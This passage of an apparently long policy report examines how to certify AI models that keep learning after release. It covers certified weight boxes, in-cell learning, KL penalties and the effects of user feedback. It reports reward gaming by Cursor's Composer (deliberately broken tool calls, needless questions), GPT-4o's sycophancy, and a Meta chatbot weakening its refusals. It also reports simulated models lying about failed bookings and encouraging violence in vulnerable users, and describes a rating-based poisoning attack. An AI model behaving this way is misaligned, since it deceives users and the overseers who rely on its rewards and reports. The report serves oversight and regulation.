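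These guarantees also depend on the patients and the source of the data staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods fail to control the error rate when conditions change. This is a problem for continual learning, because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to keep updating a model.

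Reusing the same test data is also a problem because the manufacturer can gradually learn which changes score well on it. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing on newly collected data, but such data can be scarce in medicine. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes telling the manufacturer only whether each update passed. The manufacturer's next proposal can then depend only on a list of passes and failures, which limits how many different updates it might submit. Over ten rounds there are at most 1,023 possibilities, and the regulator can divide one error budget among them. Fibresolve's developers reused their 300 patients for one update, which carries a modest risk, but the risk would grow if they reused them for ten.

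### Plans for general-purpose models

A PCCP depends on a stated use. The patient monitor has a clear purpose, and its manufacturer can collect cases in which doctors agree on the right answer. A general-purpose chatbot may write code, draft contracts and discuss a user's illness on the same day, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or new intended uses. A chatbot that learned from its users would probably involve both.

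The monitor's manufacturer needed a new application because it wanted to advertise an ability that had appeared during ordinary retraining. A rule based on the manufacturer's claims works reasonably well for a device that can only sound an alarm. But chatbot users can discover and use a new ability that the developer has never advertised or even noticed, so such a rule would miss many of the changes that matter for safety.

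A developer could instead list the harms that updates must not make more likely. For example, a plan might permit nightly training on programmers' feedback if, within stated margins, the new model is no more likely than the certified one to write malware when asked, and no better at certain dangerous tasks. The EU's Code of Practice uses a similar comparison for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Such a plan would cover only the hazards that someone had thought to test.

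A long list of tests would also block many good updates. If a harmless update has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests and a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100. Larger test sets would help. If they raised the chance of passing each test to 99.9 per cent, the update would pass all 100 about 90 per cent of the time, but the developer would have to run these larger tests before every update.

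Plans approved in advance are more practical for narrow products, such as code-completion tools, than for general-purpose models. For a narrow product, a regulator could approve the reward, the training data sources and the tests for each checkpoint, then let the developer update the model every few hours. The tests would have to cover misuse as well as code quality. For a general-purpose model, a plan could cover a few well-understood changes, and any other material change would require a new audit. The developer might also promise to keep the weights within a fixed distance of the certified ones, but a regulator could rely on that limit only with evidence that every model within that distance behaves acceptably.

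## Keeping updates inside a certified region of weights

A certified region is a range of weights around the audited ones within which the model has been proved to meet a stated requirement. As long as updates stay inside it, the developer can keep training the model on users' reactions without retesting that requirement, because the proof covers every resulting version.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find certified regions of weights and keep updates inside them. The method works on small classifiers but has not yet produced a useful certificate for all the weights of a large language model. Its guarantees concern average performance, so an update that satisfies them can still cause rare harms.

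### What the guarantee promises

Let θ be the certified weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be a loss that measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct answer y. In the simplest case the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An update mechanism M takes the weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

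E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the inputs that the requirement covers. With δ = 0.05, the updated model gets at most 5 per cent of those inputs wrong, whatever data its users supply. This includes data that an attacker wrote to corrupt it.

The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything. A mechanism that ignores all new data is δ-safe if the certified model already met the requirement.

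A certified region, which the paper calls a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weights that contains θ and has an average loss of at most δ at every point. Any training method becomes δ-safe if software moves the weights back into this set whenever they leave it. A set containing only θ would qualify but leave no room for learning, so the method searches for the largest qualifying set. Because searching through regions of every shape is intractable, the experiments use boxes, which give each weight a minimum and maximum value.

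### A model with two weights

Take a toy coding assistant that gives each request a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ measures how clearly the user wants code and x₂ counts signs of misuse. It complies if the score is positive and refuses otherwise. The certified weights are w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = −0.5. A harmless request with inputs (2, 1) scores 1.5, so the assistant complies. A malicious request with inputs (1, 3) scores −0.5, so it refuses.

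If w₁ can move by up to a₁ in either direction and w₂ by up to a₂, the harmless request's score can fall to 1.5 − 2a₁ − a₂, and the malicious request's score can rise to −0.5 + a₁ + 3a₂. The box is safe for these two requests if the harmless score stays positive and the malicious score stays negative.

If each weight can move by up to 0.12 in either direction, the malicious score stays at or below −0.02. But moving w₂ raises that score three times as fast as moving w₁, so we can let w₁ move further if we let w₂ move less. With a₁ = 0.24 and a₂ = 0.08, the highest malicious score is still −0.02 and the box is a third larger. This box allows w₁ between 0.76 and 1.24 and w₂ between −0.58 and −0.42, and the harmless score never falls below 0.94 inside it.

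Now users reward compliance, and training would move the weights to (1.40, −0.45). The malicious request would then score 0.05, and the assistant would comply. Projection moves each weight that is outside the box to the nearest permitted value. It reduces w₁ to 1.24 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the malicious request scores −0.11 and the assistant refuses. Projection takes little compute even for a large model, because it only requires comparing each weight with two stored numbers.

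The developer may also want to protect a skill the model learned later. If that skill requires w₁ to stay between 1.10 and 1.60, w₁ has to stay where the two ranges overlap, from 1.10 to 1.24. Each further requirement can shrink the box again, and learning has to stop if nothing is left of it.

### Bounds for a whole network

Interval bound propagation extends this calculation to networks with several layers. For each unit, software computes the lowest and highest output that any weights in the box could produce, then passes that range to the next layer. After the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer's score is higher than all the others, every model in the box gets that test case right. Checking a case takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model on it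 normally.

The ranges computed by interval arithmetic always contain the true ones, but they can be much too wide, because the method treats related values as independent. For example, a unit's output might range from 0.9 to 1.1. If two later units copy that output and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the range 0.9 to 1.1 from itself and gives −0.2 to 0.2.

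Such errors grow as networks get deeper and wider. Uncertainty in the early layers passes through all the later ones, so a usable box may have to leave the early layers almost frozen. Tighter methods of calculating the bounds need more computation. The basic method also assumes that a unit's output never falls when its input rises. Liu and colleagues test Qwen3 language models, which break this assumption because their activation function dips slightly before it rises. The assumption can be relaxed, but this makes the method harder to scale up.

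### Searching for a large box

The search for a large box has two competing goals, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine in one expression:

size of box + λ(δ − worst-case loss).

The worst-case loss is the average, over the test cases, of the highest loss the interval bounds allow. The search alternates between adjusting the box to increase the whole expression and adjusting λ, which sets the penalty for exceeding the limit δ. When the worst-case loss exceeds δ, λ rises until shrinking the box increases the expression. In the toy model, this kind of search would give w₁ an interval three times as wide as that of w₂.

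Each answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for the search to follow. The search instead uses the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and a final check of the box uses accuracy itself.

A larger box is not always more useful. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that best allowed the model to learn its next task appeared early. The later growth seems to have been mostly in weights that hardly affect the output. The method therefore saves boxes along the way, so that training can use the one that best suits the new data.

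### From test cases to all inputs

The interval bounds cover only the test cases, whereas the requirement concerns every input of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the margin needed to get from one to the other. For a loss between 0 and 1, N independent test cases and a probability β that the certificate is wrong, it is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 test cases and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, the developer therefore has to show a worst-case rate of at most 3.5 per cent on the test cases. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 2.3 million cases.

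The paper applies this correction to a single updated model, but the interval bounds support a stronger conclusion. For each test case, they give an upper limit on the loss of every model in the box. The average of these limits is a single quantity that the developer can estimate with the usual margin, and no model in the box can have a higher average loss. Repeated approval tests use up an error budget, but with this limit the developer could make thousands of updates inside the box without doing so.

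This works only if the developer fixes the box before checking it on the test cases, because a search that has used those cases may find a box that suits them by luck. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data when they discuss the margin, but their main algorithm searches for the box using the dataset the model has just trained on. An auditor should keep a fresh set of cases for the final check. If the auditor also uses that set to choose among 100 saved boxes, the margin rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

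The test cases must also be drawn independently from the population the certificate covers. An auditor who tests only the hardest cases can't apply the formula to ordinary use. The certificate may also stop applying when users start asking for different things.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds for every model in a finite set, but the margin grows with the number of bits needed to describe the chosen model. Under the simplest bound of this kind, an adapter with 65,536 four-bit numbers, tested on 10,000 cases, would have a margin above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The paper gets useful results from updates with much shorter descriptions. Its certificate applies to one population of prompts, one system prompt and one set of sampling settings, so changing any of these could invalidate it even if the weights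 stayed the same.

### Why rare harms escape

A limit on the average loss allows a model to fail completely on a small group of inputs. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a serious attack, a model that complies with every such request adds only 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate, far below the 1.5-point margin. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such request. More test data wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could comply with all of these requests and still meet a 5 per cent limit on overall failures.

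The developer could instead certify a limit on the failure rate for malicious requests alone. With 10,000 of them as test cases, the margin would still be 1.5 points, even if every model in the box refused them all. If a product received 400 million requests a day, about as many as Cursor Tab does, and one in 10,000 were malicious, it would get 40,000 malicious requests a day. A failure rate of 1.5 per cent would then mean about 600 harmful answers a day. A sharper formula for tests with no failures reduces the limit to 0.05 per cent, or about 18 a day.

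Even that number is reliable only if future attackers' requests resemble those in the test set. Attackers can try many versions of a request and keep the ones that work, so the average over past requests may badly underestimate their success rate.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, and avoids sampling by listing every dangerous situation. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid without falling through holes in the ice. Engineers list the safe moves for every square from which some move could lead into a hole. The method then finds a box in which every policy chooses a safe move on all of those squares, and it projects the weights back into the box after every training step.

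Because the list is complete, this proof needs no statistical margin and covers rare situations as fully as common ones. It assumes that the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The larger obstacle for a chatbot is that nobody can list every dangerous request and every acceptable reply.

### Experiments with certified boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on two image benchmarks and two kinds of text classifier. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which the model learns one pair at a time. Split-CIFAR10 does the same with ten kinds of animal and vehicle. One kind of text classifier detects hate speech, and the other labels reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

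| Test | Weights that could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | Competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, even when the model had to distinguish all the digits seen so far |
| Split-CIFAR10 | A classifier at the end of a ResNet18 image network | More accurate than the other methods at telling animals from vehicles; naming all the classes remained hard for every method |
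| Hate speech | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Often slightly less accurate on the new dataset, with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original one |
| Multilingual sentiment | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Similar to a method without guarantees for several of the language models |

The certificates were useful but conservative. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy other methods achieved. This is normal for a guarantee, since the minimum has to hold for the worst model in the box.

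The box can also leave too little room to learn. In a two-task version of Split-MNIST, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair of digits. The researchers used sample data from the second task to choose which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze, leaving more room for the weights the new task needed. Accuracy rose to an average of 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of at least 15 points across runs. Without this sample, the best average was 39 per cent. A developer whose model learns from live users may not know in advance what the model will need to learn.

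Keeping some data from earlier tasks also helped. The developer can use it to calculate a new box around the current weights, which restores some of the lost room for updates. With 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed a strong replay-based method on the hardest version of Split-MNIST. But reusing the same examples to choose each new box would weaken the statistical guarantee unless the developer also kept fresh data for the final check.

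The method takes a modest amount of computing time at this scale. Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to search for the box, while ordinary training took 16 seconds. InterContiNet, an earlier method that also confines weights to intervals, took 70 seconds, and its intervals tended to shrink until the weights had little room to change.

The certified models are tiny compared with a chatbot. The two convolutional layers in the Split-MNIST network have about 1,800 weights between them. The text experiments use large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, but those models stay frozen, and the certificate covers only the classifier that reads their output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle handle arbitrarily large models, but acknowledge that useful guarantees for such models need careful design.

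This makes certified boxes more promising for a safety filter than for the chatbot it protects. A developer could freeze a large model, train a small layer to recognise malicious requests, and keep updating that layer inside a certified box. The certificate would limit how much worse the filter could get at catching the attacks it was trained on, but wouldn't cover new kinds of attack.

### In-cell learning

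Liu and colleagues also confine each weight to an interval, but their in-cell learning protects the released model file rather than the model's behaviour. Each weight of a 4-bit model moves only within its rounding interval, or cell, so rounding the updated weights again reproduces the released file.

Take again the weight stored as 0.2, whose cell runs from 0.15 to 0.25. The method keeps 1 per cent of the cell's width clear at each end, so the weight can move by 0.049 in either direction. Training adjusts a number u, and the server uses the weight

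w = 0.2 + 0.049 tanh(u).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. If u is 1, the weight becomes 0.237, and if u is 10, it comes very close to 0.249. No projection is necessary, because the formula can't produce a value outside the cell, whatever value u takes during training. In a full model, two thin matrices like those of an adapter generate the values of u for each layer.

An auditor has to check the updated weights with the scales stored in the original file. In a simple example from the paper, two weights, 1.00 and 0.80, share a scale equal to the larger one. Values above 0.8615 times the scale get the top code, so only the first weight gets it. An update may move the first weight to 0.87 without changing its code. If the auditor then recalculates the scale, it becomes 0.87, and the second weight's code changes even though the update didn't alter that weight, because 0.80/0.87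 = 0.92 is above the threshold.

The cells hold a surprising amount of information. Liu and colleagues tested published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 on 507 questions about real facts, of which the original models answered fewer than 2 per cent correctly. After training, average recall was 94.3 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 96.9 per cent for the 4-billion and 96.3 per cent for the 8-billion. In a separate run, their own 4-bit version of the smallest model recalled all 99 lottery draws in the test, which it could not have worked out from general knowledge.

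Repeated updates leave the weights less room to move. If the example weight has moved to 0.237, the nearer wall is only 0.012 away, and the next update can move the weight by at most that much. Liu and colleagues taught the 8-billion-parameter model six batches of 500 invented facts. It learned 76 per cent of the first batch but only 38 per cent of the sixth, and in a second run the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. The reduced room explains only part of this decline. When they gave the smaller model its full cells for every batch, its ability to learn still fell by half.

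To restore room for further updates, they rounded the updated weights to a new 4-bit file after every second batch. On the 8-billion-parameter model, each rounding changed about a third of the codes, so an auditor would have to treat the result as a new release.

The updates also damaged other abilities. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 67.7 to 59.5 per cent after the first batch, when every code was still intact. By the end it was 54.0 per cent, a loss of 13.7 points. Scores on three other benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

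### When weights left their cells

In each of two six-batch sequences on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one weight out of 1,409,286,144 left its cell at the sixth update. The formula rules this out in exact arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues attribute both violations to rounding. They found the violations because their software checks every weight after each update.

An early run on the larger model failed on a much larger scale. Some cells were too narrow for 16-bit storage to place a value reliably inside them. When the researchers repeated the setup under controlled conditions, 37,443 weights left their cells after one update. Freezing the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks solved the problem and left almost as much room for updates. Certified boxes face the same risk, so an auditor should check the numbers the server loads rather than rely on the formula that generated them.

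### Why a matching file is not a safety certificate

Validation of the release doesn't carry over to the updated model, so Liu and colleagues expect an auditor to rerun the behavioural tests on the served weights.

In one experiment, they trained an ordinary adapter until it broke a 4-billion-parameter model, then moved every weight back into its cell. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million on a set of narrative passages, compared with 24 for the released version. The cells around that release therefore contain at least one useless model, so it is impossible to prove that every model inside them retains basic language ability.

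Liu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same six batches without the cell limits, and the result supports the same conclusion. By the end, 29 per cent of the model's weights had left their original cells. Its HellaSwag score fell by 14.5 points, about as much as it did with the limits. With one run of each kind, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the limits clearly didn't prevent the damage.

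In-cell learning makes updates easier to undo. The certified file stays exactly as the auditor examined it, and the developer can return to it by discarding the separate update file. A third party can also confirm that each weight has stayed within a known range. This check is useful alongside an update log, but a regulator who wants evidence about refusals would still need to test them after each update.

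### Soft limits

Most developers who want to limit drift use softer methods, which discourage a model from changing without forbidding it. A common one in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty. Training maximises

average reward − c × D(new‖certified),

where D is the KL divergence between the new and certified models' outputs, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

A large enough reward can overcome any fixed penalty, so the amount of drift depends partly on what users reward. Suppose the certified model complies with a dangerous request 10 per cent of the time, and users give compliance one more unit of reward than refusal. Under this formula, the best policy multiplies the odds of complying by e^(1/c). The new model then complies 23 per cent of the time with c = 1, 45 per cent with c = 0.5, and 94 per cent with c = 0.2.

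Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights directly. The penalty grows with the square of each weight's change and is larger for weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a strong enough reward can outweigh this penalty too. In their grid worlds, agents trained with such penalties forgot their safety constraints when they learned a new task, while agents confined to the certified box did not.

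Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In one of Liu and colleagues' six-batch sequences, the model kept only 19 per cent of what it had first learned from the opening batch, but it kept 85 per cent when half of the later training material came from earlier batches. Replay protects only what the examples represent, and it can also make the model worse. Repeating one fixed set of general text made the model memorise it, and perplexity on other text from the same source rose from 24.6 to 172.

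Soft limits can protect behaviour better than a hard limit on the weights. Liu and colleagues trained two updates on different subjects and added both to one model, keeping every weight inside its cell. Perplexity on the narrative passages rose from 29 to 106. When they also penalised each update for changing the model's output on unrelated text, perplexity stayed at about 30, and the combined model recalled 87 per cent of the facts, compared with 67 per cent without the penalty.

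One way to turn such a penalty into a certificate would be to calculate how much drift a given movement of the weights can cause. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where δ here is the vector of weight changes and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to each combination of changes. The full matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so Liu and colleagues used only its diagonal, which treats each weight separately. Their estimate was too low by a factor of 16 for small random movements and 383 for movements that filled the cells, and they conclude that it must not be used to certify anything.

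Developers can use soft limits inside a certified region to help preserve abilities that the proof doesn't cover. If they use soft limits alone, an auditor can rely only on tests of each new version.

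## What learning from live user feedback does to a model

How tightly developers should limit weight updates depends partly on what users reward. Supporters of continual learning expect feedback to move a model towards what users want, while critics expect it to move the model away from the behaviour that auditors examined. Both can happen at once, because users sometimes reward behaviour that an auditor would reject.

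### How Cursor Tab learns when to suggest code

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

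0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10 per cent the expected reward is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at any chosen value t. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

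Cursor wanted its main model to stop producing poor suggestions, so it updates that model's weights. Its rival GitHub Copilot once used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15 per cent. A filter like that could learn from users while the main model stayed frozen.

It does this with a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The update follows the average of

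reward × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. The average has to cover actions chosen by the current model. After an update, however, all the recorded reactions are to the previous model's suggestions. If that model made a certain kind of suggestion 1 per cent of the time and the new one makes it 20 per cent of the time, the old records say little about something the new model does often.

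Cursor trains its Tab model on "on-policy" data, which has to come from users of the current version, so it releases a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. If each version had to wait for a two-week audit, Cursor could take only about 26 training steps a year, instead of 12 to 16 a day.

Users of the resulting model saw fewer suggestions and accepted a larger share of them, so the training achieved roughly what the reward specified. But under the simplified reward, an accepted suggestion receives 0.75 whether or not it has a security flaw.

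RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method on a small open model, with a language model as judge in place of programmers. The small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, surpassing a model in the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. But the judge's scores served as both the training reward and the final test, so the small model may partly have learned what this particular judge scores highly. A simulation can show that a model can learn from a certain reward, but not whether real users would give that reward.

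### How Composer learns from whole tasks

Composer edits files and runs commands, so its users react to larger pieces of work. Each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens from these interactions and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor deploys the new version only if its internal tests, including CursorBench, show no significant decline. In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

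Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The figures suggest that the product improved on the measures Cursor chose, but they don't cover refusals or code security.

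Developers can avoid experimenting on customers by training against simulated ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training an agent through repeated conversations with a frozen user simulator. An auditor could then examine the finished agent before anyone used it. Cursor objects that people are much harder to simulate than computers, so the agent also learns the simulator's errors.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

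Cursor's model Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6. Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, which amounts to a reward of 0, so making a broken call was the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the expected reward of an honest attempt. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the problem.

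Through the other loophole, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking more questions worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

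The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect without live users. A model trained on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Penalizing common ways of gaming the reward reduced the problem.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because people trying to finish their work will object, whereas cheating on a benchmark just raises the score. They add that each attempted hack acts as a bug report, and that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want.

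In both of Cursor's examples, however, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor's software threw away the evidence of broken tool calls, and monitoring revealed the unnecessary questions. Users' frustration may have helped, but someone at Cursor still had to notice the problem and change the reward.

The argument also depends on users seeing what went wrong in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The reward can reflect a crash within that hour, but not a security flaw that an attacker finds six months later.

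Some faults are hard to recognise even during use. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic (inclined to agree with users and flatter them) than the other. Only seven participants could describe the difference, and some participants blamed their own prompts for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help. Even so, participants rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. Ratings can therefore carry useful information about a fault that users can't explain, though they are less useful when people enjoy the fault.

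### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update was a single release of fixed weights, but its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

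The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. If OpenAI had updated its model as often as Composer is updated, it would have produced about nine more checkpoints during the two days of monitoring, each trained partly on reactions to a sycophantic model.

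User feedback helped cause the problem, get the update approved, and later reveal the mistake. The incident shows that a harmful change can pass an A/B test. OpenAI altered several things at once, so the incident can't show how much of the change came from ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to describe known limitations even when an update is small. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A disclosure rule that relied on the developer's forecast of whether a change would be material would therefore not have required OpenAI to announce it.

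### When people prefer the worse answer

Controlled experiments support the idea that people reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they were right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

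Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

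Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But they were well below average where users had acted against their own values on the model's advice, often because they expressed regret. Ratings were therefore low for some harms that users recognised during the conversation, but not for other harms.

These data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The same users might have rated an answer without the risk even more highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not much change how common such replies were. A broader reward may therefore remove some of the bias in raw user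 ratings, although this one did not actively discourage disempowering replies.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested what happens when a developer trains a model on users' reactions. They trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's messages, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in how much weight training gave the Love reward, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

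| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The most heavily trained version learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in every message. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer's reward, by contrast, had led it to ask too many.

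About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The strongest training produced about 28 more hearts and about 2,080 more messages containing "bye" per 100,000 messages. A company that tracked only hearts would have considered the training a clear success.

The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both trained versions. Training on user reactions can therefore weaken a model's refusals even when the users aren't malicious.

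This is stronger causal evidence than the GPT-4o incident, because Han and colleagues changed one thing and measured the result with real users. It doesn't show how far the model would have drifted over many cycles, because they trained each version on a fixed set of past reactions and did not keep updating it from its own conversations.

### Manipulation of a vulnerable minority

An average can also hide what a model does to a few users. In an early simulation for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In the four kinds of scenario they built, the model gave therapy-like support, booked travel, advised people who were considering a harmful action, or answered political questions. The simulated users gave good ratings in some situations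 where the model had behaved badly.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For instance, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, since the user could not see the error. In the therapy scenarios, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval.

In another test, only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while treating the others properly. A tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of meeting none of the vulnerable ones.

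Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every user gave exploitable feedback, and they showed none when only 2 per cent did. Adding safety examples to the training improved some test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered bad conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged people to give up on the trip.

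Williams and colleagues conclude that a tester may need prompts from the training distribution to find such behaviour. Outside auditors usually don't have these. An update log that gave an auditor access to the training conversations would therefore help more than one that recorded only benchmark scores.

The experiment used small models and scenarios designed to elicit bad behavior, so its rates don't apply to commercial products. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. Later work by Cheng, Han and their colleagues confirms with real people that users can reward bad answers and that training can exploit their reactions. Neither study tested whether training leads models to single out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

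### False claims and insecure code

Users can also mislead a model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any customer can. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them supplied by the attacker. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose a false statement about an invented animal 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

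The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At that scale it went back to its original knowledge, and in a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16 per cent of its answers contained the planted material. Code was more vulnerable. After training with the smaller dataset, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained an insecure pattern the attacker had promoted. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, so rerunning a capability benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

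The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than Cursor Tab's daily requests. Commercial developers may also have filters that the experiment lacked. The result gives developers of products that learn from the public a good reason to test code security before every update, but it doesn't show that a few hundred ratings could corrupt Tab.

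### Learning from what users write

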